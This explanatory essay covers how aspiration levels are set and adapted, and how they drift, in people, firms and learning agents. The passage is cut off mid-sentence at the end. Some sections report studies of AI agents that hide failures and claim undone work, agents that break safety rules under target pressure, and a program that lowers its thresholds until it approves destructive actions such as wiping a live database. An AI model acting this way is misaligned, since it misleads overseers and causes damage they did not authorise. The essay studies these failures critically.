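# How aspiration levels are set, adapted and drift in learning agents

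## What an aspiration level is and what it does

An aspiration level is the value an outcome must reach for an agent to count it as good enough. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Psychologists introduced the term around 1930, and economists took it up in the 1950s to explain how people choose when they know little and cannot calculate much. Computer scientists now build similar levels into programs that learn from experience, sometimes calling them satisfaction levels, thresholds or targets. Aspiration levels usually rise or fall in response to results, and this changes what the agent will accept next and how long it keeps looking.

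Someone looking for a flat wants to pay at most €1,200 a month, have at least 50 square metres and live within half an hour of work. She views flats one at a time, turns down four and takes the fifth because it meets all her requirements. Stopping there saves her further searching, but she will never know whether a larger, cheaper flat was on the market that same afternoon. If the search had lasted two months, she would probably have begun to think that 45 square metres was enough.

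### Simon's proposal

The social scientist Herbert Simon modelled behaviour of this kind in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed that people can assign a value to every possible outcome and choose the option with the highest value, or the highest expected value if the outcomes are uncertain. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in decisions of any complexity, and set out to describe a procedure they could carry out.

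The procedure first reduces the scale of values to two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. When there are several criteria, each has its own required value. If V<sub>i</sub>(s) is the value of outcome s on criterion i, and k<sub>i</sub> is the value required, then s is satisfactory when V<sub>i</sub>(s) ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every i. The flat-hunter therefore never has to work out how many euros a square metre is worth to her. An option passes only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, so a flat whose landlord may soon raise the rent to €1,400 fails. She examines the options in sequence and takes the first that passes.

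Stopping at the first satisfactory option can greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In each of the two positions he tried, a player who stopped on finding a move that led to a clearly won position had fewer than 100 lines to examine.

Simon used a house sale to raise an objection to the two-valued scale. A seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, so the scale seems to omit something the seller cares about. One reply is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then has no list of offers to rank and only has to judge whether each offer is acceptable.

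A fixed aspiration level doesn't guarantee that any option will meet it, or that only a few will. Simon therefore let the level move. When the chooser finds satisfactory options easily, the level rises until few options meet it. When she repeatedly fails to find one, it falls until it is feasible, meaning that at least one available option meets it. Simon called this "a vague principle" and left its exact form open. He noted that the chooser can also respond to failure by keeping the level and widening the search, as the flat-hunter would by looking in other districts. More persistent choosers rely more on widening. Simon also thought that upward and downward adjustments probably differ in strength.

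The idea that success and failure move the aspiration level came from psychology. The survey *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the term to Tamara Dembo, who wrote of an *Anspruchsniveau* in 1931, and to Kurt Lewin, who used "level of aspiration" in English in 1935. In experiments that Lewin and others ran in the 1930s and 1940s, people repeated a task, such as throwing rings at a peg, and named the score they were aiming for before each attempt. The named score typically went up after a success and down after a failure. Simon introduced the word "satisficing", for searching until an option meets the aspiration level, in a second paper in 1956.

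### Satisficing, maximising and the cost of looking

In Artinger and colleagues' summary of Simon's basic model, an agent sets an aspiration level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the agent changes the level by some amount and resumes searching. A textbook maximiser would instead compare every option and take the best. Few people could do that when looking for a flat, so the more serious alternative to Simon's model is a maximiser who takes the cost of searching into account. The economist George Stigler proposed this in 1961. His searcher continues only while the expected benefit of another look exceeds its cost.

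A small calculation shows how close the two come. Suppose a flat is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 100, and each viewing deducts 2 points from the flat-hunter's overall payoff. If she already has a flat of score r, one more viewing brings an expected gain of (100 − r)²/200. This gain equals the 2-point deduction when r = 80, so she should take the first flat that scores 80 or more. If each viewing deducts 8 points, the threshold drops to 60.

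An onlooker would think she is satisficing, because she searches in sequence and stops at a threshold. Artinger and colleagues point out that optimal search rules often take this form, so a threshold alone does not distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser. The two differ in where the threshold comes from. The maximiser derived 80 from the distribution of flats and the cost of a viewing, both of which she had to know in advance.

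In Simon's house-sale example, the best acceptance price on any given day equals the price the seller can expect to get if the house stays unsold that day and the seller acts optimally afterwards. The seller can compute this price by working backwards from the last day, but only with practically complete information about future offers. Simon expected an ordinary seller to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in, without calculating probabilities.

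Car dealers seem to do the same. Artinger and colleagues describe an earlier study of the online used-car market by Artinger and Gigerenzer. Virtually all dealers in it started with a high price, held it for a fixed time and then cut it, usually by a predetermined amount, until the car sold. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot could have different prices only because one had been there longer. Dealers with more competitors nearby held each price for a shorter time, which suggests that they had adapted the routine to their market but does not prove that it earned them as much as possible.

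Some economists treat satisficing as a form of optimal search, in which the chooser maximises after counting the costs of thinking. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, rejects that reading, as does the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, summarises Gigerenzer's objection that weighing the cost of further search against all its future benefits may take more knowledge and computation than the original problem did. The objection is strongest when the chooser knows least. Artinger and colleagues accept that when the options and their probabilities are known, optimisation is the standard and satisficing can fall short of it. They argue that simple satisficing rules can do better than elaborate ones when nobody can list the possible outcomes or no computer could find the best option.

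Satisficing can lead someone to reject a better option and later accept a worse one, as the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) shows with a hotel booking in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. A traveller wants a room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. The traveller finds an excellent room at $100 with a good rewards programme, but rejects it because it is six miles away, and later books a barely adequate room near the top of the price range. The rewards programme didn't count because it was not on the list, being $50 under the limit earned no credit, and a low price could not make up for an extra mile. If shown both rooms side by side, the traveller would probably switch to the first.

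### Deciding how to decide

If a searcher should account for the time and effort of looking, she should presumably also account for the time and effort of working out how long to look. This thought is the starting point of a regress argument by Reinhard Selten, a German economist who, in the tradition of Simon, built a theory of aspiration levels for agents with several goals. Selten argued against the idea that a limited agent could be rational by optimising its own way of deciding.

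Thorstad uses retirement savings as an example. The basic problem is how much to save this year. Deliberation takes effort and can go wrong, so there is a prior problem of which method of deliberation to use. Choosing a method also takes effort, which raises the problem of how to choose one. The same reasoning applies to each new problem, so the series never ends, and an agent that insisted on optimising at every stage before acting would never act.

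Economists and philosophers have tried to stop the regress of deciding how to decide in different ways. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...*, Barton Lipman (1991) warned that attempts to model limited rationality were unlikely to succeed without a solution to the regress. His own solution, as Thorstad describes it, proves that the series of problems converges to a limit containing all the agent's options, including its options for deliberating, so an optimal choice can be defined there. The mathematics may be sound, but the limit typically lies uncountably many steps up, which makes it a poor fit for an agent that cannot think for long. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed simply stopping at some stage and satisficing.

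Thorstad doubts that satisficing stops the regress of deliberating about how to deliberate. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order in which to examine the options and a rule for adjusting the level, and can deliberate about each of these, which restarts the regress. Thorstad argues that how to act and how to deliberate are separate questions that don't have to be solved together. Each can have a rational answer, and people only ever face the first few questions in the regress.

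The regress implies that no agent can have optimised everything about the way it decides, so at some point it relies on a procedure that it has not compared with all the alternatives. It can still optimise within that procedure, as with the threshold of 80, which is right given the figures for flats and viewings above. The regress also gives no reason to prefer any particular aspiration level or any rule for changing one. In a 2011 lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten made a separate argument, based on computing power, that does not depend on the regress. The standard theory of rational choice requires consistent judgements of preference and probability, but checking a body of judgements for consistency is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Selten concluded that human beings cannot be the decision makers this theory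 describes.

### The level inside a learning agent

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe an agent that learns from experience in the terms of reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate result was. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards, usually to maximize the expected return. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

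An aspiration level gives such an agent a simple rule, which is to keep any option that meets the level and switch otherwise. For example, an agent might face two options, one that always pays 10 and one that always pays 7. It does not know the payoffs and happens to try the poorer option first. With a level of 8, it switches to the better option after one round and stays there, for a total regret of 3. With a level of 6, it never leaves the poorer option, and its regret after 100 rounds is 300. A level of 12 is not feasible, so the agent keeps alternating between the two options, and its regret after 100 rounds is 150.

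The right level in this example is above 7 and no higher than 10, but the agent cannot know that until it has tried both options. This is the main reason to let results change the level. The agent starts with a level that may come from its designer or from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. It compares each result with the level, and the comparison affects whether it stays or searches, and whether it repeats an action or drops it. A rule then updates the level, for instance by moving it part of the way towards the latest result, and the cycle repeats.

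The aspiration level shapes the agent's behaviour, and the results of that behaviour in turn move the level. An agent that has settled on the option paying 7 sees only payoffs of 7, so it cannot learn from them that another option pays 10.

The same cycle can also cause trouble when several agents go through it at once. Wall simulated managers in a firm, each responsible for part of a larger set of yes-or-no decisions. Each manager followed Simon's principle, adjusting both their aspiration level and the number of options they were willing to examine. As the managers' decisions became more interdependent, the aspiration levels began to oscillate, sometimes dropping below zero, and the managers searched so intensely that they risked destabilising the firm.

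### Adaptation and drift

An aspiration level adapts when a stated rule changes it in response to results. It drifts when its changes add up to a movement that nobody decided on. The same series of changes can be both adaptation and drift.

Suppose the flat-hunter hands the search to a letting agent, which makes her the principal. She asks for at least 50 square metres and agrees that the agent may lower the minimum by 2 square metres after every fortnight without success. Each cut is adaptation. After ten unsuccessful fortnights, the agent is looking at flats of 30 square metres, which she would have refused at the start. She agreed to the small cuts but never considered their sum, so the movement from 50 to 30 is drift. The same fall would not be drift if she had worked out beforehand where the rule would lead and accepted it, or if she now looked at the figure and approved it.

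Drift in this sense can also go upwards, as when a run of lucky finds leaves a searcher with demands that nothing on the market meets. Nor is drift always a mistake. The letting agent may have discovered that there are no flats of 50 square metres at that rent. The encyclopedia article *Satisficing Behavior* describes the adjustment of aspirations to present results as psychologically healthy and also as "a possible source of disaster", since habits can outlive their usefulness. When a cut happens, the principal can't tell whether it corrects an unrealistic demand or gives away something she needs, because in both cases the level falls by two square metres after a bad fortnight. She can limit the damage by setting a floor below which no adaptation may take the level. If she rules out anything under 40 square metres, the agent's rule has to stop after five cuts, and she decides on any further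 reduction.

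## Who sets the first level, and on what grounds

Any rule for adapting an aspiration level needs a starting level. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Selten's 1998 acknowledgement that his theory covers how levels change from one period to the next but leaves open where the first ones come from. He also left open how an agent forms expectations about its options before adaptation starts.

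Adaptation does not always correct a poor first level. Suppose the agent that was stuck on the option paying 7, with a level of 6, now moves its level halfway towards the latest payoff after each round. The level rises towards 7 but never passes it, so the agent still never tries the option that pays 10.

### The possible setters

Some levels come from what an agent needs to survive. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give the example of an animal that looks for food at one of several feeding grounds and has to eat about once every two days. If it forages once a day, and finding food counts as 1 and finding none as 0, its level should be at least 0.5. With a lower level it could settle at a ground where it slowly starves, and with a much higher one it might keep leaving grounds that would have fed it. A level set this way doesn't depend on how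 good the grounds are, so they may all exceed 0.5 or all fall short of it.

A target based on financial need has the same limitation. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of New York cab drivers, most of whom aimed to earn double the rent on their cab for a twelve-hour shift. On rainy days more people want a cab, so the drivers reached their target early and went home, just when another hour would have paid best. The rent is the same in any weather, so a target based on it ignores how much there is to earn that day. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that the drivers could have earned more in less time by planning over weeks or months.

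The designer of a program may be able to calculate a level in advance. For an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with different chances of a reward, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi put the ideal level halfway between the best chance and the second best. If those are 0.8 and 0.6, the level is 0.7, which only the best option meets, though the agent still has to find that option. Few designers know these two chances for the setting where their program will run. Their own interests may also influence the level they choose. A designer who will be judged on the quality of the results has a reason to set it high and let the search run long, while one who pays for the computing has a reason to set it low.

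Users know what they want from a result but often don't know what is available. Asking for too much also does them little harm, at least for a while, if someone else does the searching. The flat-hunter who pays a letting agent a fixed fee may as well start by asking for 70 square metres. The agent would rather she asked for 45, because the search would end sooner.

Past data on what others have achieved are a good guide as long as conditions stay the same, but someone still has to decide where in that record to set the level. Beckenkamp (2004), in *Is there an optimization in bounded rationality?*, concludes that the best threshold in binary sequential decisions is the median. Suppose a seller will get two offers and must accept or refuse the first before seeing the second. If she accepts the first only when it is above the median of past offers, she gets the better of the two 75% of the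 time. If she accepts it only when it is in the top tenth, the figure drops to 59%.

People who set targets for others often want harder targets than that. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade in which AI agents run the firms, the experimenters deliberately set a revenue target of $20,000, more than any model had reached without a target. Some reinforcement-learning systems infer a target return from recorded data, and the choice of data and of a point within it also determines how demanding the target is.

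A level can also come from what other agents achieve. In 1976 the chairman of the Continental Illinois bank announced that within five years its lending would match that of any other bank. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, the bank then pursued borrowers aggressively and bought loans from smaller banks that had lent very riskily, and the government eventually had to bail it out. A rival's results show that the level is reachable, but not that another agent can reach it at an acceptable risk. A superior who assigns the level gains from any extra effort that a high target brings out, while the subordinate does the work and takes the blame for a miss.

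The agent usually knows the most about its own efforts and results, but it also has the strongest reason to keep the level low if others judge it by whether it meets that level.

### The threshold an optimiser would set

*Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2009) describes a shopping problem in which the ideal aspiration level follows from three numbers. A shopper wants a television, and prices across shops follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 200. Each visit costs 15 in time and effort, and the shopper can return to any earlier shop at no extra cost. The shopper tries to minimise the price paid plus the cost of the visits.

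Let x be the lowest price so far. Another visit helps only if the new price p is below x, in which case it saves x − p. If f(p) is the probability density of the prices, the shopper should stop at the x for which the expected saving equals the cost of a visit:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> (x − p) f(p) dp = 15

Prices below zero are rare enough here to ignore, so the left side equals 200 × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)]. Here z = (x − 1000)/200 is the distance of x from the mean in standard deviations, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The two sides are equal at z ≈ −1.055, or x ≈ 789. About one shop in seven charges 789 or less.

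The table shows the expected saving for several values of x. It also shows what a shopper would spend on average by using x as a fixed threshold, with no limit on visits.

| x | Expected saving from one more visit | Average total cost with x as threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 79.8 | 870.4 |
| 900 | 39.6 | 820.4 |
| 800 | 16.7 | 789.5 |
| 789 | 15.0 | 789.1 |
| 700 | 5.9 | 836.8 |

The threshold stays the same however much time is left. Rosenfeld and Kraus explain this with a result the economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979. The lowest price so far can only fall as the search goes on, so the expected saving from another visit can only shrink, while the cost of a visit stays at 15. If the next visit isn't worth making, no later one will be either, so the shopper never has to look more than one step ahead.

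A threshold of 800 is almost as good as 789, so the shopper doesn't need the exact solution. Misjudging the price distribution costs her more. If the mean price is really 1100, the right threshold is 889. A shopper who sticks to 789 will visit about 17 shops instead of 7 and spend 953 on average instead of 889. She could avoid much of that loss by raising her threshold once she saw that the first few prices were higher than she expected.

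### What student programmers chose

Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 41 computer science students, all advanced undergraduates or graduates, to each write a program that would do the shopping. They told 14 students to make the program perform as well as possible and 27 to make it imitate their own way of shopping. After two weeks, the students saw how their drafts compared with others' and had another week to improve them. Their grades depended on the programs' performance.

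None of the students computed the threshold of 789, although several used a similar cutoff such as 800. Over 50 runs per program, the average cost was 828 in the group told to maximise and 835 in the group told to imitate themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant. The optimal program averaged 789, and the best student program in each group came within two points of it.

Three judges, two of them independent of the study, classified the programs by reading the code, the logs and the students' descriptions. On average, they found that 6.3 programs used only the price and 5 visited a fixed number of shops and bought at the cheapest. The other 29.7, about 73%, combined the two. These programs bought at once if a price was below some level, but after a maximum number of shops they bought at the lowest price found so far.

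Rosenfeld and Kraus treat this fallback as a retreat in Selten's sense, because the shopper gives up the original level and accepts a worse price. The comparison is only partly fair, because the students had fixed both the level and the moment of giving up in advance. Most of these programs had a single planned concession rather than a level that kept changing in response to results.

In a second problem, 57 other students wrote programs to run a monopoly by setting a price and a quality over 50 periods. A program could have worked out the two unknown constants from its first two results, but none did, and average profits were more than 30% below the optimum. The judges found elements of Selten's theory in about 44 programs, mainly because those programs dealt with one variable before the other. In about half of the 44, however, a formula fixed in advance set the second variable, and only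 5 programs went back and forth between the two variables.

The shopping study suggests one answer to Selten's question. The students had a computer, all the information they needed and a good reason to optimise, yet those told to maximise wrote programs that performed much like the programs of those told to copy their own behaviour. The first level in a program may therefore be little more than its designer's idea of a good price.

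### Why an agent can satisfy itself

An agent that controls its own aspiration level can meet it by getting a better outcome or by lowering the level, and lowering the level takes no effort. If the level falls far enough, any outcome will satisfy the agent.

Setting one's own level does no harm in the television problem, because the shopper pays the price and the search costs herself, whatever level she chooses. It becomes a problem when an agent gains merely by meeting the level. If the letting agent earns its fee by finding any flat that meets the requirements, and may also change them, it can loosen them to fit the first flat on its books and collect the fee.

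Hegelich and colleagues describe a program that has to choose among several proposed actions on a computer system, each of which would do serious damage, such as wiping a live database to free up disk space. If the program keeps lowering its aspiration levels until something passes, it will approve one. In their design, an operator sets the starting levels and a floor for each goal, and the program rejects every proposal if none clears the floors.

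To prevent this, a principal has to control the starting level and the measurement of outcomes as well as the floor. If the agent chooses the starting level, it can begin just above the floor so that it never has to lower its aspirations. If it also decides how to measure the outcome, it can count the balcony and report a 44-square-metre flat as 50 square metres. The principal must also decide what the agent should do when no option meets the floor. An agent that can report failure without penalty has less reason to distort the measurement. Ordóñez and colleagues, in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), list how people manipulate goal setting for their own benefit among the questions that researchers have yet to answer.

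### Levels that others assign

People who can't change the level or the outcome can still lie about the outcome. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested how often people do this in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. One group was told only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, and a third had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they reached it.

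The goal of nine words came from a pilot study with 70 people, where it was the 90th percentile. However, the instructions described it as "difficult, but realistic" and said that many students had managed it. Participants in the do-your-best group made nine words in only 12% of rounds.

Afterwards the participants checked their own work with a dictionary, recorded whether they had made nine valid words in each round, and put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. They believed nobody could connect the two, but the researchers could match them because each person had received a unique set of letters in a final round.

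In the do-your-best group, 10.5% of participants claimed at least once to have made nine words when they had not, compared with 22.7% of those given the goal alone and 30.2% of those given the goal and the money. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that payment adds to the effect of a goal. False claims were most common after near misses. When participants had made eight words, they claimed nine in 15% of cases in the do-your-best group, 34% with the goal and 48% with the goal and the money.

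Schweitzer and colleagues offer two explanations for the near misses: a small lie is easier to justify, and missing by one word hurts more than missing by five. Miscounting could also turn eight words into nine, and it probably accounts for some of the 15% in the do-your-best group. But people who miscount should also sometimes fail to claim a success. The two kinds of error were about equally common in the do-your-best group, while errors in the participants' favour clearly outnumbered the others in the groups with goals.

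Most participants were honest even when they could have taken money unnoticed, and only one took a dollar without also claiming to have earned it. Participants made 5.5 words per round without the goal, 5.8 with it and 6.2 with the money, differences that could have been due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues think the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort to raise output. They also caution that they tested only assigned goals, and that people might behave differently with goals they set themselves.

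### The dispute over goal setting

The experiment became part of a wider argument in *Goals Gone Wild*, where Ordóñez and colleagues claimed that researchers had overstated the benefits of specific, difficult goals and largely ignored the harm. In one of their examples, the retailer Sears required its car-repair staff in the early 1990s to bring in $147 an hour, and the staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. In another, Ford planned a car, the Pinto, that would weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. To meet the deadline, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when hit.

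The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had spent decades showing that such goals improve performance, replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009) that the case rested largely on anecdotes. They accepted the word-game experiment but asked whether its finding was typical. Ordóñez and colleagues conceded that it was not, but argued that this was because most goal-setting experiments give participants no opportunity to cheat. They predicted that experiments offering that opportunity would find more cheating.

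Locke and Latham have a point about the anecdotes, because a list of disasters leaves out the many firms that set hard targets without a scandal. But experiments in which nobody could cheat can't show that goals don't encourage cheating. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one experiment with 154 students, which supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an assigned level can increase false reports when people check their own work in private.

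Researchers who test AI agents now often give them an opportunity to cheat. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) put obstacles in the way of 11 agents based on language models as they carried out instructions. All 11 commonly hid failures and claimed to have done work they had not done. The experiment varied the obstacles but not the target, so it does not show that a higher target leads to more false reports.

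*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to the question of assigned levels. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent is under pressure to reach a performance figure and could break ethical, legal or safety rules to do so. One version of each scenario orders the agent to reach the result, and another only mentions an ideal figure, so that researchers can compare the effects of a command and a softer incentive. When the models were later asked to assess the actions they had taken under this pressure, they often judged them unethical.

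## How a level follows the agent's own results

Once an agent has a first level, its own results can move it. Many models do this with a weighted average of the old level and the latest result:

new level = (1 − w) × old level + w × latest result

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and determines how fast the level moves. Suppose a salesperson aims for 10 sales a week but makes 6 every week, and w is 0.2. The level drops to 9.2 after the first week and 8.56 after the second, each time closing a fifth of the remaining gap between the level and actual sales. After ten weeks it is about 6.4, so the salesperson is nearly satisfied with results 40% below the original aim.

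Written another way, the rule adds w × (latest result − old level) to the old level. Organisation researchers call the difference in brackets the attainment discrepancy. Over time the level becomes an average of all past results that gives older results less weight. With w = 0.2, the last three results carry about half the weight.

A small w reduces the effect of luck on the level. If sales vary at random around a steady average, a level with w = 0.2 fluctuates a third as much as sales do, and a level with w = 0.8 about four-fifths as much. With the faster level, an ordinary week after a lucky one looks like a failure and may prompt a needless change of method. This may be why slowly adjusting levels led to higher performance in *Sticky Aspirations* (Greve, 2002), which simulated managers who change strategy after falling below their level. But a small w also makes the level slower to adjust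 when conditions change permanently. If sales fall from 10 to 6, the level takes 14 weeks to come within 0.2 of 6 when w is 0.2, but only two weeks when w is 0.8.

### How fast real levels move

In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March gave the rule its best-known form for firms. They added the results of comparable firms as a third term and assumed that the three weights sum to one. Researchers have since tried to measure the weights, and their estimates differ widely.

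*Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992) studied groups that played the top management of simulated firms. A simple model, in which groups adjusted their aspiration level in response to the attainment discrepancy (the gap between their result and that level), described the levels more robustly than models based on theories of how people form expectations. The levels also had an optimistic bias and did not always move in small steps.

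Even a slight optimistic bias can keep a level permanently above the agent's results. If the salesperson adds a constant b to the level every week, on top of the usual adjustment, the level settles b/w above the results. With w = 0.2 and b = 0.1, someone who makes 6 sales a week ends up aiming for 6.5. The slower the level adjusts, the larger the gap.

Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found the same two influences in a real company, where a unit's new level rose with its old level and its attainment discrepancy. A unit that outperformed similar units tended to get a lower level than these two influences would suggest. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that managers try to even out such differences. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, describe the data as coming from the branches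 of a large bank and report that the old level had the strongest influence.

Among large American companies, the latest result seems to matter far more. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, examined the sales targets that 388 listed firms used to decide executives' bonuses between 2006 and 2016. They estimated a weight of 0.844 on last year's sales and 0.051 on last year's target, and found no significant effect from the typical sales of other firms in the industry. Rescaling these weights to sum to one gives a w of about 0.94, which would move the salesperson's level from 10 to about 6.2 in one week.

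These figures are less precise than they look, because old targets, new targets and past sales were almost perfectly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate. The targets also determined people's pay, so they may differ from the levels that managers privately considered good enough. Still, Luo and Shinkle found that firms in less stable industries put more weight on last year's sales and less on the old target, as an agent should if old results go out of date quickly.

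Sinha and colleagues found a negative weight on the old level. They analysed 336 attempts by teams of business students to run a simulated battery maker, where each team set its own sales target every year. The weight was 1.313 on the latest sales and −0.213 on the old target, so teams whose targets had been high relative to their sales tended to set lower ones the next year. Teams went bankrupt if they missed their target badly once or narrowly several times, so they had good reason to overcorrect. The weights did not sum to one, and the best-fitting model allowed results above the level to have a different effect from results below it. Simon had also expected upward and downward adjustments to differ in strength.

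The evidence therefore supports the general form of the rule better than any particular value of w. People adjust their levels to their results, but how fast depends on the consequences of falling short and on how quickly their situation changes. A designer who wants a program to adapt as people do can't just copy a value of w from these studies.

### Eroding goals

Results that stay at 6 bring the level down to 6 and no further. The level can fall much further if the results depend on it. Suppose the salesperson paces the week's work by the target and always ends up 5% short. If L is the level and w is 0.2, the next level is

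0.8 × L + 0.2 × 0.95 × L = 0.99 × L

The level loses 1% a week. After fifty weeks it is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of its starting value. In general, a constant relative shortfall g multiplies the level by 1 − gw each period. The table shows how much of the original level remains after fifty periods.

| w | Results always 5% short | Results always 10% short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 78% |
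| 0.2 | 61% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 2% |

The shortfall is 5% in both the first week and the fiftieth, so a supervisor who compares each result with the current level has no more reason to worry at the end than at the beginning. Only a comparison with the original level would show that sales are now more than 40% below it. If nobody makes that comparison, the fall is drift, even though the salesperson has followed a stated rule every week. An average of past results also leaves out any disaster too rare to have happened yet.

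In system dynamics, a field that models feedback in organisations and other systems, this pattern is called eroding goals. Lowering the goal is usually quicker than improving performance, and each cut makes improvement seem less urgent.

The outcome then depends on whether the agent's results or its level moves faster. Suppose the salesperson starts with a level of 10 and sales of 6. Each week, sales rise by 10% of the remaining gap and the level falls by 20% of it. They meet at about 7.3, with higher sales closing a third of the gap and the lower level closing the other two-thirds. If the level fell by only 5% of the gap each week, they would meet at about 8.7, because a level that falls more slowly gives the agent more time to improve.

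A rule that lets the level only rise would prevent erosion, but it would also make increases caused by luck permanent. Suppose the salesperson usually makes 10 sales a week but makes 20 in one exceptional week. With w = 0.2, the level rises from 10 to 12. Under the ordinary rule, it would drift back towards 10 over the following weeks. If it can only rise, it stays at 12 and every ordinary week counts as a failure. An agent that responds to failure by trying something else would then keep abandoning a method that works. A floor avoids this problem if someone sets it at a level the agent can realistically achieve, because a lucky week does not raise it.

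### When declines become acceptable

The averaging rule is harder to control when an agent applies it to changes in performance instead of performance itself. Wall simulated a firm whose managers used the rule this way. They accepted an option only if they expected it to improve their current performance by at least the aspiration level. The level started at zero and, after each period, moved halfway towards the manager's latest change in performance.

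Suppose a manager's performance drops by 0.10 because a colleague has changed something. The manager's level moves from 0 to −0.05, so an option with an expected loss of 0.04 is now good enough. If performance fell by 0.05 in every later period, the level would stay at −0.05 and the manager would never see a shortfall. If sales kept falling, the salesperson would see a shortfall every week, because a level set in sales lags behind them.

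In Wall's simulations, the levels swung around zero rather than falling steadily. The managers misjudged options by small random amounts, and each assumed that the others would not change their decisions. Both mistakes led to unexpected losses, which pulled the levels below zero. When the managers' tasks were independent, the swings were small, and they disappeared if the managers judged options perfectly.

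Wall compared the performance of the satisficing managers with that of "hill-climbers", who accept a new option only if it looks better than what they have. Each firm had four managers with three yes-or-no decisions each, and the simulation ran for 250 periods. When the managers' decisions affected one another moderately, the satisficing firms finished at 86% of the best possible performance on average, while firms whose hill-climbers looked at two small changes per period reached 89%. But the satisficing firms found the best combination of decisions more often, in 9.8% of runs compared with 6.8%.

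Accepting a temporary loss can help an agent leave a mediocre solution that no small step would improve, which may explain the higher rate of complete successes. But the satisficing managers also searched more widely, which could explain the successes without the negative levels. The negative levels may not be the cause of the lower average either. Hill-climbers who looked at six options per period never knowingly accepted a loss, yet their firms averaged only 75%. Those firms changed their plans in 84% of periods, compared with 60% for the satisficing firms and 11% for the hill-climbers with two options. Much of the shortfall probably came from managers repeatedly disrupting one another's plans.

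### When a moving level changes what an agent learns

A level can affect learning as well as search. In the 1950s the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller modelled an agent that chooses each option with some probability and changes the probabilities after every result. The agent moves the probability of the chosen option towards 1 if the result exceeds the level and towards 0 if it falls short, by a fraction proportional to the difference. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000), let the level in such a model move towards the agent's payoffs. Wall cites their paper as one source of the averaging rule.

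This kind of agent can recover from an initial level that is too high if the level moves. With the earlier options, which pay 10 and 7, and a level fixed at 12, the agent always becomes less likely to repeat the option it has just chosen. If it learns in small steps, it ends up choosing the better option only about 61% of the time. If the level follows the payoffs instead, it soon falls to between 7 and 10. Only the better option is then satisfactory, and the agent learns to choose it.

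When rewards are random, a moving level can make the agent choose the better option less often. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. With a fixed level of 0.1, successes have a strong effect and failures a weak one, and the agent ends up choosing the better option about 90% of the time. With a level of 0.5, failures count as much as successes. The better option still fails one time in five, and each failure pushes the agent back towards the worse one, so the agent chooses the better option only 67% of the time. A level that follows the agent's average result settles at about 0.72, and the figure falls to 62%.

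A fixed level of 0.7, which is ideal for these chances in Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's analysis, does no better. Their agent compares the level with an option's average result, but a Bush–Mosteller agent compares it with single results. Those are always 0 or 1 here, so even the best option often falls short of the level. Lowering the level to 0 is also unsafe, because failures would then have no effect and a few early successes could lock the agent into the worse option. When several such agents play a game, each one's level also depends on what the others do.

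### Baselines in policy-gradient learning

Some learning methods compare results with a moving average that looks just like an aspiration level, yet its height makes no difference to what the agent learns on average. Policy-gradient methods describe a policy by a set of adjustable numbers θ and change them to increase the expected return. If the agent chooses action a and receives a return R, it changes θ in proportion to

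(R − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. The baseline b is often an average of recent returns. The update makes the action more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

The expected update is the average over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. As long as b does not depend on which action the agent chose, its contribution to this average is

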